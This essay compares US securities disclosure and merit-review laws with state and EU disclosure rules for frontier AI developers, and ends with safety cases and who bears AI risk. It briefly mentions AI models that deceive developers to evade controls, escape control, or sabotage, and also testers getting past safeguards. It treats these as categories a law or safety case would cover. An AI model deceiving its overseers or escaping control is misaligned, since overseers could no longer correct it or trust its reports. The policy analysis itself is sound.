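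In 2012 Congress instead relaxed the rules for newly public companies with less than about $1 billion in revenue. According to the Cato Institute's digest, Dharmapala and Khanna (2014) compared the companies that benefited with 33 that had gone public slightly too early to qualify. As the bill moved through Congress, shares of the companies that benefited rose 3 to 4 percent relative to those of the other 33. The sample is small, but the result can be reconciled with the one from 1964. Investors learn a great deal from a company's first audited accounts. By 2012 the requirements had accumulated for decades, and investors may have valued the last few at less than they cost.

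De Fontenay is more sceptical of compulsory disclosure. The disclosure laws cover risky corporate bonds but not corporate loans, even though large loans now trade much like bonds. If investors valued compulsory disclosure, she argues, they would favour the bonds, yet the loan market has been growing faster. But she acknowledges that almost no individuals buy these loans directly. The buyers are institutions, which can require audited accounts in the contract, whereas someone with $500 to put into Dry Creek cannot.

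### Kansas and its imitators

Merit review began with Joseph Dolley, a banker who became bank commissioner of Kansas in 1909. He surveyed the state's banks and concluded that customers were withdrawing their savings to buy securities. He helped write the state's 1911 securities law and was then responsible for enforcing it (Mahoney and Mei, 2025, *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation*). With some exceptions, nobody could sell a security in Kansas without the commissioner's permission, which he was to grant only if "in his judgment" the security promised "a fair return". A company that did any business in the state before getting permission committed a crime. Laws of this kind typically also let officials inspect a company's property and charge it for their travel.

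Unlike the later federal Act, these laws also did not require a company to tell investors anything. The company gave its information to the official, who decided on investors' behalf. This matters when interpreting Hilke's count of state disclosure rules.

Records support Dolley's claim that he turned down most applicants. Between March 1911 and April 1913, 111 companies applied to sell securities in Kansas and 49 received approval. He also urged other states to pass similar laws. Twenty-four had done so by the end of 1913, half of them closely copying the Kansas law, and by the early 1930s every state except Nevada had a blue sky law.

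States had motives besides investor protection for passing blue-sky laws. In *The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws*, Mahoney (2003) compared explanations for the laws by looking at when states adopted them. States with strong progressive lobbies were more likely to pass some kind of law, but the kind they chose depended more on how many small banks they had, since these banks competed with securities salesmen for people's savings. He also found that stricter laws raised small banks' profits. These laws could protect investors as well as banks, but an official whose main job was to look after banks had some reason to see danger in any investment that drew deposits away from them.

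### What the blue sky laws cost

Mahoney and Mei wanted to know what happened to companies whose securities officials refused to approve. Nobody kept state-by-state records of securities sales, so they used the census of manufacturing, which recorded manufacturers' capital (buildings, machinery, inventory and unpaid bills owed to them) every five years from 1899 to 1919. Manufacturing capital grew more slowly in the 30 states that had passed blue sky laws before 1919 than in the other 18.

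In 1899, the states without early laws had about two and a half times as much manufacturing capital as the states with them, and their capital was already growing faster before Kansas acted. After adjusting for railways, school spending, coal and other factors, the researchers found no significant difference in the earlier trends, so the result depends heavily on those adjustments. The effect was not statistically significant for just the five states that passed laws between 1914 and 1918.

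Their other tests support the same conclusion. After states adopted these laws, their residents received less in dividends than would otherwise be expected. Annual business failures rose by about 2.6 per thousand businesses, compared with a norm of about nine per thousand in 1909. Both results are consistent with sound companies having trouble raising money.

For Kansas itself, they built a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of states without a law whose manufacturing had tracked that of Kansas since 1880. By 1914 Kansas had 16 percent less manufacturing capital per person than its twin. The researchers repeated the exercise on 21 states that had no law yet, as if each had passed one, and none showed as large a gap relative to the usual error between the state and its twin. This is reasonable evidence that something happened in Kansas, but it is less certain that the blue sky law caused the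 whole gap. Some sixty refusals seem too few to explain a 16 percent difference in three years, unless the law also deterred many companies from applying.

Earlier researchers had found the laws beneficial. According to Mahoney and Mei, Agrawal (2013) found that publicly traded companies in the same era issued more shares, grew faster and paid higher dividends after their states adopted blue sky laws. Brüggemann and colleagues (2018) found that from 2001 to 2010, shares were easier to buy and sell in states with stricter laws. They studied mostly small companies that traded over the counter and whose offerings were not registered with the SEC.

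Mahoney and Mei reconcile these findings with their own by noting that studies of traded companies leave out any new company that officials turned away. Officials were familiar with companies that were already trading, and refusing them would have been politically risky. These companies could also raise money through brokers in New York. The threat of refusal might even have persuaded them to treat shareholders better, which would explain Agrawal's results. A new company with no record and only local investors had none of these advantages. Brüggemann's study covers a later period, when most state laws had been redrafted to resemble the federal Act and required disclosure to investors.

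The explanation is persuasive, partly because of the incentives it implies for the official. He would take the blame if he approved a fraud and it collapsed, but nobody would blame him for a factory that was never built because he refused approval. Mahoney and Mei expect an official in that position to refuse too often, and Dolley seems to have done so.

Their study is mainly about companies, however. It shows how many factories may have been lost because of merit review, but it does not estimate how much money Kansans would otherwise have lost to swindlers. Judging the system from the investor's side requires knowing how the approved securities performed.

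### Merit review on top of disclosure

By the 1970s, every company selling shares across state lines had to satisfy the SEC's disclosure rules, but only some states also applied merit review. In *Minimum Quality Versus Disclosure Regulations*, Hilke (1987) used this difference to test whether, among offerings that had met the federal rules, those that also qualified for sale in merit states turned out better.

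He followed common stocks issued in 1973, 1976 and 1979 until the end of 1983. To decide which states were strict, he read their laws and used surveys of underwriters and securities lawyers. He classified sixteen states as strong users of merit standards. Their rules typically capped the underwriters' pay, limited cheap sales of stock to insiders, or restricted the offering price based on past earnings. Most also had a general clause requiring the offer to be fair.

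Over holding periods of two and three years, the typical variation in returns was about 11 percent lower for stocks that qualified in the merit states, a difference that Hilke called statistically significant but small. Their average returns were about 4 percent lower, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. A cautious person with all her savings in one or two new stocks might have welcomed the lower risk despite the lower returns. Someone who owned many stocks had less reason to, because diversification would already have reduced much of the risk.

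Merit-state officials showed little skill in telling good stocks from bad. Outside the 1973 group, merit states on average let through about 70 percent of the stocks that went on to do worse than the market. They kept out nearly the same proportion of high performers as of low ones, and Hilke thought the pattern looked close to random. The merit states rarely all reached the same verdict on a stock, and a large majority of stocks failed to qualify in at least one of them.

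He ran a second test on mutual funds, with more than 330 funds in each group and ten states that applied extensive merit standards. He found no significant average effect on risk or return. Some of the funds that merit states commonly excluded had among the best long-term records in the country. They had invested in gold, oil and new technology companies, and the states had rules against such investments. All three did well that decade, so the rules might have looked better in a different one.

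Hilke's method could not isolate the officials' own judgment, because he counted a stock as unqualified whether the state had refused it or the company had never applied. He also left out purely local offerings, where fraud may have been most common. And he noted that states almost never rejected an offering formally, because their staff negotiated changes or the company withdrew. If Dry Creek's promoters gave up half their free shares to satisfy Ohio, buyers in New York would get the better terms too, and a comparison between the two states would not show the benefit.

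He was also measuring what merit review added to disclosure, because no modern state used merit review alone. His results therefore cannot show which system would serve investors better on its own. Once companies had to publish the facts, merit review modestly reduced investors' risk but did not detectably raise their returns, and it narrowed their choice of investments. Together with the gains that Greenstone and colleagues found after 1964, these results suggest that disclosure was probably the better system for investors. They do not show that disclosure protected investors well, since the average new stock in Stigler's study was a bad purchase in the 1950s, as it had been in the 1920s.

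None of these researchers measured harm to outsiders. Suppose Dry Creek struck silver, paid its shareholders handsomely, and let its waste run into a town's drinking water. The company would count as a success in a study like Stigler's or Hilke's. The evidence for disclosure is about investors' money, so applying it to the hospital's patients requires a further argument.

The same caution applies to the evidence against merit review. State officials were trying to judge whether a security was a fair deal for its buyers, which meant guessing at future profits. With an AI model, officials can test before release whether it can break into hospital software. Hilke himself expected minimum standards to work best where people want much the same thing and cannot easily use the information they are given. The first condition fits hospital security better than investing, because patients probably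 agree that the hospital's computers should keep working, while investors differ in how much risk they want to take.

### Apple in Massachusetts

Opponents of merit review often cite Apple's 1980 public offering. Paul Atkins, a former SEC commissioner who became its chairman in 2025, did so while arguing against giving federal officials power over "risky" financial products. By his account, Massachusetts prohibited the sale of Apple's shares because they were "too risky", and Apple did not try to sell them in Illinois, where the rules were strict. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted him in *When is a new financial product “too risky”?* under the question "Can this be true?"

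Atkins's story fits what Hilke found about the two states. Massachusetts and Illinois are both among the sixteen states he lists as applying merit standards most strongly to common stocks. Limits on price relative to past earnings were among the most common rules, and a young, fast-growing company with an expensive stock is the kind that would break one. The story is believable, but this evidence doesn't prove it, and Atkins told it long afterwards to make a political point.

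The ban would have cost Massachusetts residents less than the story implies. Merit review applied to the company's own sale of new shares. Hilke explains that later sales between investors did not involve the company and did not need its registration. A resident could presumably have bought Apple stock on the open market soon after the offering and kept it for the next forty years. She would have missed the offering price and any first-day rise.

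Apple is also a single stock, remembered because it did so well. A fair assessment of merit review in Massachusetts would have to include the companies the state turned away that went bankrupt. Hilke's figures are better evidence for the same complaint because he counted the failures as well as the successes.

### The law of 1996

A company in Apple's position today would not need permission from Massachusetts. In 1996 Congress passed the National Securities Markets Improvement Act, which rewrote the section of the 1933 Act that had left state securities laws in force. States could no longer require registration of securities listed on the main national exchanges, or judge their merits. The same limits applied to mutual funds, where Hilke had found no benefit from the states' efforts. States could still prosecute fraud and collect fees.

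Merit review survived mainly for offerings too small or obscure to be listed on a major exchange. Dry Creek would still have to persuade an official in any state that kept merit review.

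## What would a disclosure law make AI developers publish?

The laws American states have passed so far require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of how they tested it for those risks. None requires a developer to publish an argument that the model is safe. Some researchers want a law that requires such an argument, called a safety case.

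### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, has the full text. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

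The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines more narrowly than the phrase suggests. The model has to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also has to do so in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human supervision
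- escaping the control of its developer or user

Suppose a criminal takes the model that is better than most professionals at breaking into hospital software and directs it step by step through an attack that kills sixty patients. On a plain reading, the second category does not cover this attack because a human supervised all of it, but it would if the model had acted by itself. The law may therefore not cover the danger that a hospital would worry about most, and the developer could leave it out of its documents.

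A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

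The law lets each developer decide what its framework says. An analysis for the California Assembly observed that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could set its threshold for danger so high that no model would reach it. But a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. If the framework promises certain safeguards for any released model that could help with a bioweapon, releasing one without them is illegal. This gives the company's lawyers a good reason to keep its promises vague.

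The transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else they did to follow the framework.

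A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue therefore has to publish only the seven basic facts. If the developer of the hospital-hacking model took in $400 million last year, it would have to publish which languages the model supports but would not have to mention hacking. The ban on misleading people about catastrophic risk would still apply to it, but the statute's fines apply only to large developers.

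Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and any death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, so theft of the weights alone does not count. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

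The public will not see these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals and summaries once a year, so a hospital choosing software could not use them to find out which model to avoid. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from internal deployment, normally every three months.

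Employees may disclose some of what the companies leave out. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law. These staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, but the section of the law that protects them does not mention journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), written for staff at AI companies, explains that an older law protects other employees in California who report a breach of SB 53.

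Nobody has to approve the model at any point, and the developer can release it at the same time as it publishes its transparency report. Unlike the Securities Act, the statute provides for no waiting period or stop order. The attorney general can only sue for a fine afterwards.

### Does any model reach the threshold?

*California’s Disclosure Gambit*, a Stanford Law School essay critical of SB 53, says that "no current foundation model meets" the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If so, the law would have applied to almost no developers when it passed.

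The claim was probably already wrong when the governor signed the law in September 2025. Developers rarely publish their computing figures, but Epoch AI, a research group that estimates them, had already put xAI's Grok 3, released that February, at several times the threshold. That estimate is plausible. In 2024 xAI had a cluster of roughly 100,000 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of that size does 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

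In January 2026, Kodama and Chen took it as settled that the California and EU rules govern OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, among other companies. They give no computing estimates, so this is only weak evidence about any particular model. Still, it would be surprising if a leading developer remained below the computing threshold at the end of 2026.

A harder problem is that computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. As training gets more efficient, someone may build a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations that can do what last year's largest models did. The California legislature conceded in the act that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future. From January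 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, and the two now have almost the same wording on thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk and the contents of the transparency report.

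The remaining differences mostly make New York stricter. In the amended text from the New York State Senate, a framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail", and the developer must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the law and can make rules, including ones that require developers to publish more. The SEC can likewise add to what a registration statement must contain, but California's emergency office has no such power. New York is weaker on whistleblowers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI safety rules by the think tank CSIS, lists RAISE as one of the few without protections for them.

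One section of the New York act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles licensing, but the act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a company because its model is dangerous. The act requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but nothing about any model. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue of the smallest company it could apply to. The office can add questions to the form, so the filing could become more demanding, much as the SEC's review did after Baldwin Bane started writing letters.

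Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Unlike the other two, its law requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check companies against their own published commitments (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

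### The European Union

European rules require more information from developers, but most of it goes to officials. The EU's AI Act applies its safety duties to developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice. According to Kodama and Chen, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, and Meta declined.

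Under the Code, a signatory sends the European AI Office a report on each new model, with the risk assessment and the company's reasons for going ahead. The company has to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, how much margin for error it has left, and what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgment. The public gets a summary at most, and only if publishing one would help people assess or reduce the risks.

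The Code also covers risks that SB 53 seems to miss. It covers cyber offence in general, which would include attacks where a criminal steers the hospital-hacking model. Companies must report the theft of weights within five days, even if no one is hurt, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Independent evaluators should normally test each new model, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days with it before release. That is longer than the waiting period in the Securities Act, but the company decides whether the results should stop the release.

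| | Securities Act of 1933 | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public sale of a security | Release of a new or substantially modified model | As in California, plus a company filing before any work on a model in the state | Putting a model on the EU market |
| Contents | 32 items, including certified accounts | Safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and their results | As in California, with a more detailed framework | Full risk assessment and reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
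| Recipient | The agency and the buyer | The public; incident reports go to the state in confidence | As in California | The AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary |
| Waiting period | 20 days | None | None | None |
| Power to stop | Stop order if the document is materially false or incomplete | None; fines afterwards | None based on the model's safety; fines afterwards | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

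With AI, officials may be the ones who can use the information, because the European Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, which a hospital's patients cannot do. Louis Brandeis would still have objected to the European arrangement, because he wanted the facts to reach the buyer.

### Why supporters want publication first

Supporters of these laws mostly accept that the laws are incomplete. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers know the most about their models, so they design the safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, and government checks what they say. The phrase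 "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned and which shaped the law.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, reaches a similar view from the free-market side. It compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is reasonable, since a legislator listing required tests in 2023 would have written them for chatbots, and they would have been of little use for agents that can work alone for a day.

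The Carnegie argument is stronger on trust than on verification. California's emergency office receives incident reports and summaries, but the statute gives it no right to rerun a developer's tests or see the full results. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge some of this, saying that California needs better arrangements for evaluating models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They leave open how much detail a framework should contain, which will largely decide whether anyone learns much from one. Since the work was done, one of the writers has moved to Anthropic and another to the emergency office, so the group is well informed but not entirely detached.

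Developers have themselves asked for laws of this kind. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a national transparency standard with light, flexible requirements for only the largest developers. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint that would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint would also strengthen the federal centre that tests AI models. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress that same week, contained frontier provisions that closely followed the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

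The developers' support suggests that the requirements would add little to their work, though it does not show that the requirements are weak. The legislature said in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A federal version would require little more of them, and it would remove the risk of a state passing a tougher law.

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed copying the law nationally for roughly this reason. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quoted the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". The group still supports disclosure, and in October 2026 it proposed requiring developers to reveal how they use AI to build new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). SB 53's transparency report does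 not have to cover this, although the Carnegie writers consider AI that automates AI research one of the main problems the law leaves unsolved.

### The objection from Stanford

The best-known complaint about SB 53, from a Stanford Law School essay, is that companies have to "articulate what they are doing rather than prove" that it works. A developer could truthfully report that it consulted biosecurity experts, ran a series of tests and added safeguards, even if the safeguards fail.

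The essay overstates the point a little, because large developers have to report that they carried out assessments and also summarise the results. Its score of 1.75 out of 5 for the law means little, because the list of principles behind the score is so long that, as the essay admits, no statute could satisfy all of them.

The main objection still holds, however. SB 53 does not require a developer to explain why its results justify releasing the model. The developer of the hospital-hacking model could report that the model refuses 98 percent of attempts to misuse it, without explaining why that rate is good enough. If each attempt is independent, the chance of getting past the refusal at least once in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A 98 percent refusal rate therefore gives little protection against someone who keeps trying, unless the developer also catches people who make repeated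 attempts.

### How a safety case works

In a safety case, the developer spells out this reasoning. The method comes from older industries. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the method to advanced AI and described four kinds of argument a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Later that year Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for the first kind, applied to cyberattacks.

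A safety case consists of a main claim, an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, and evidence for each of those. Suppose the main claim is that a model gives no meaningful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer first has to define "meaningful" help, for example as raising a novice's chance of completing a set of difficult laboratory tasks by more than five percentage points compared with using the internet alone. The argument might then rest on four smaller claims.

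1. Novices who have the model do at most five points better. In a trial, 12 of 100 volunteers with the model completed the tasks, compared with 10 of 100 who had only the internet.
2. The trial brought out everything the model can do. The volunteers had training in how to use it, and a version that did not refuse their questions.
3. The tasks are fair stand-ins for the steps that defeat most people who try to make a weapon. Biosecurity specialists chose them for this reason.
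4. Nobody can make the released model more capable than the one in the trial. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and does not let customers retrain the model.

If all four are true, the main claim follows. But the first one has a hole in it. The trial found a difference of two points, and with so few volunteers the uncertainty is large. The usual margin of error for a difference between two groups of size n is

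1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who succeeded. Here it comes to 8.7 points. The true effect could therefore be anything from about 7 points worse to 11 points better, and the developer has promised no more than 5. If the success rates stayed the same, it would need about 835 volunteers in each group to rule out a larger effect.

A transparency report could describe the same trial by saying that 200 volunteers took part and the model made no statistically significant difference. This would be true and would reassure most people. The safety case is more useful because the developer commits to a number, and a reader can check whether the evidence supports that number. It also shows what would have to change if the developer posted the weights. Anybody could then retrain the model, so the fourth claim would be false and the developer would need a new argument.

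The developer of the hospital-hacking model could not make this kind of argument, because its own tests show that the model can do the harm. It would have to argue that its safeguards are good enough. Clymer and another group of colleagues worked through an imaginary example in 2025, in which a developer pays skilled testers to get around the safeguards, measures how much time and effort this takes, and uses the result to estimate how many real criminals would give up. The estimate depends on guesses about criminals, but the guesses are at least written down, so someone who knows about crime can dispute them.

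In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, proposed that AI companies publish their safety cases. Examples are starting to appear. In October 2025 Anthropic voluntarily published a long argument that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, together with a review by METR, an outside evaluator.

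The EU Code already comes close to requiring a safety case, since it makes companies give their reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and those reasons are the core of a safety case. A law that required publication would mainly let the public read them too. Some evidence would have to stay secret, because an exact description of how a model fails on biological questions could help someone who wants to cause harm. The public version would therefore always be weaker than the one regulators receive.

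More readers could help, because the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Outside engineers might have caught the mistake if they had been able to read the safety case.

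A publication requirement would do only part of what the older system did. An oil company in British waters could not operate a platform until the regulator had reviewed and accepted its safety case, which made the system a form of merit review. Under a law that required only publication, a developer could publish the bioweapon case above without fixing the hole in it and release the model the same day.

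## Do people exposed to AI risk have the problem investors had?

Only some of them do. Investors in 1933 lacked facts about the company, and once they had those facts they could refuse to buy. A business choosing an AI model is in much the same position. But most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm are not deciding whether to buy the model, so knowing more about it does little for them unless someone else can act on the information.

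### What disclosure does for investors

Most sellers only have to avoid lying, but in America and most other developed countries, companies selling shares to the public must also volunteer information. In *Mandatory Disclosure as a Solution to Agency Problems*, Mahoney (1995) starts from this difference and asks what is special about shares.

The usual argument for securities disclosure laws is that if traders know more about a company, its share price will be closer to what the company is worth. Mahoney reports that even critics of the laws accept this goal and doubt only that the laws have achieved it.

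In 1984 the legal scholar John Coffee added that compulsory disclosure prevents wasted effort. Suppose 500 people are thinking of investing in Dry Creek, the mine with no drill holes, and each would have to pay a geologist $10,000 to inspect the claim. Together they would spend $5 million, as much as the company hopes to raise, to learn something its own geologist already knows. The company could print his estimate in the prospectus for almost nothing. Without that estimate, most of them would probably skip the inspection and hope somebody else had paid for one.

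Mahoney prefers a third explanation, that disclosure exposes self-dealing. A promoter sets up a company, picks its first directors, and has them buy his property with the public's money. The directors ought to bargain hard for the investors, but they owe their seats to the promoter. Dry Creek's promoters were in this position when they swapped a $20,000 claim for 40 percent of the shares. English judges responded by making promoters reveal their interest. In 1900 Parliament passed a broader disclosure law, a forerunner of the American one.

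These explanations call for different laws. A law meant to improve prices should require forecasts and current valuations, because traders already know the past, while a law against self-dealing should require a record of who received the money. Mahoney wants the narrower law, against self-dealing, and thinks the SEC has moved too far towards forecasts. His account of 1933 is convincing, because so much of the Act's list concerns promoters and commissions. But the share-price gains after 1964 followed a package of rules that included audited accounts as well as reports on insiders, so they do not show that the narrower law would have been enough.

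Coffee's argument carries over to AI most easily, because 500 hospitals considering the same model would all benefit from seeing the developer's tests instead of paying for their own. Mahoney's carries over least well. It concerns directors who help a promoter overcharge the company, betraying investors who trusted them with their money, whereas hospital patients have not entrusted anything to an AI developer.

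### How a price protects people who read nothing

Few small investors read a prospectus. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1984 that these investors may not need to, because they can buy at a price that better-informed traders have already set.

Suppose Dry Creek has a million shares, which now trade on an exchange. The company will be worth $40 million if it finds silver and nothing if it doesn't. People who have not read the prospectus guess that the chance of silver is one in four, so they will pay up to $10 a share. A fund manager has read in the prospectus that the chance is one in twenty, which makes a share worth $2. She borrows shares, sells them at $10, and expects to buy them back later for less. Other professionals do the same, and their sales push the price down towards $2. A teacher who buys the following week without reading the prospectus pays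 roughly what the experts think the share is worth.

The market price protects a teacher who buys shares only if experts can profit from bad news by borrowing shares and selling them short. A small mining company may have no shares available to borrow. When a company first sells its shares, there is also no market price to rely on.

The price of a chatbot subscription gives the teacher no such protection. Nobody can sell subscriptions short to push the price down. If an expert reads the transparency report and cancels, the developer loses perhaps $20 a month, and everyone else still pays the same price for the same model.

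Careful customers can still protect careless ones in another way. In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that a minority of comparison shoppers may be enough to make a seller offer everyone good terms, if the seller cannot tell them apart from other customers. If large companies threatened to leave over a flaw that leaked private records, the developer would probably fix it for all its users, unless it could limit the fix to the version it sells to businesses. But customers have little reason to complain about a model that is good at breaking into other people's computers.

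### Users, businesses, bystanders and officials

A person who asks a chatbot about her health mainly needs to know how often it is wrong, what happens to her data, and whether it might encourage her to do something dangerous. She is the one harmed if it fails her in any of these ways. In May 2025, a court allowed a lawsuit to proceed over a teenager's suicide that a chatbot had allegedly encouraged (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*). She would learn little about such harms from what the state laws on catastrophic risk require companies to disclose. Those laws do require summaries of bioweapons tests, but she would struggle to judge them. She can switch chatbots in minutes, but that would not protect her from an engineered epidemic.

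Business customers most resemble investors. A hospital buying software to schedule operations needs to know how often the model makes mistakes and whether an attacker could take control of it. It can hire someone to read the technical documents, demand compensation in the contract, or buy from a competitor. If the software fails, the hospital bears much of the loss. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection. But choosing good scheduling software does not protect the hospital from a criminal who uses another model to attack it.

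Bystanders would suffer nearly all the harm from a catastrophe. A patient who read and understood a report on the hospital-hacking model could do little except write to her representative. Organisations have more options. If the hospital's technical staff knew a month ahead that such a model would be released, they could fix the most exposed computers first.

Regulators need the most detail, including facts too dangerous to publish, and can hire experts to interpret it. They do not bear the loss themselves, apart from blame after a disaster. The SEC could limit itself to checking the prospectus because investors decided whether to buy. When an AI release endangers outsiders, nobody is in the investor's position of both bearing the risk and deciding whether to take it. An official who lacks the power to stop the release may fully understand the danger and still be unable to prevent it.

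### Fifty million subscribers

Suppose fifty million people subscribe to an AI model, and each gains $200 a year from it after paying the fee. Together they gain $10 billion, and the developer earns another $5 billion. The model also has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, spread evenly over the world's eight billion people. The expected harm is $20 billion a year (0.02 × $1 trillion), which exceeds the combined gains by $5 billion and averages $2.50 per person.

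Suppose the developer publishes all of this and every subscriber understands it. They would still buy, because each gets $200 in benefits and bears only $2.50 in expected harm. Refusing would not remove even that $2.50, since the model will exist whether or not any one person subscribes. Even if all fifty million decided together, they would compare $10 billion in benefits with $125 million, their own share of the expected harm. Some people would refuse out of concern for strangers, but only a very large boycott would make the developer withdraw the model.

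| Chance of the harm in a year | Expected harm | Cost per person | Total benefit minus expected harm | Do self-interested subscribers buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $10 billion | $1.25 | $5 billion | Yes |
| 2 percent | $20 billion | $2.50 | −$5 billion | Yes |
| 100 percent | $1 trillion | $125 | −$985 billion | Yes |

The model does more good than harm at a 1 percent risk but more harm than good at a 2 percent risk. Sales would be the same in both cases, and even if the disaster were certain, because a $125 loss is still smaller than a $200 gain. Informed customers therefore cannot be relied on to reject models that are too dangerous.

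A share price would respond to the same information. If a share would sell for $100 were the company safe, and the prospectus reveals a 2 percent chance that lawsuits will wipe the company out, buyers who care only about the average outcome will pay $98. The price falls because the buyers would bear the loss, and this gives the seller a reason to remove the danger if it can do so for less than $2 a share.

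A law could try to reproduce this for AI by making the developer pay for any harm it causes. But a developer worth $200 billion can lose no more than that, so a trillion-dollar disaster would cost its shareholders $200 billion. If the chance of disaster is 2 percent, their expected loss is $4 billion. That is less than the $5 billion the model earns, so a developer interested only in profit would still release it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it could not pay for all the damage it might do. Its share price would reflect at most a fifth of the expected harm, and less if victims could not prove in court which model was responsible.

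### The breach in Australia

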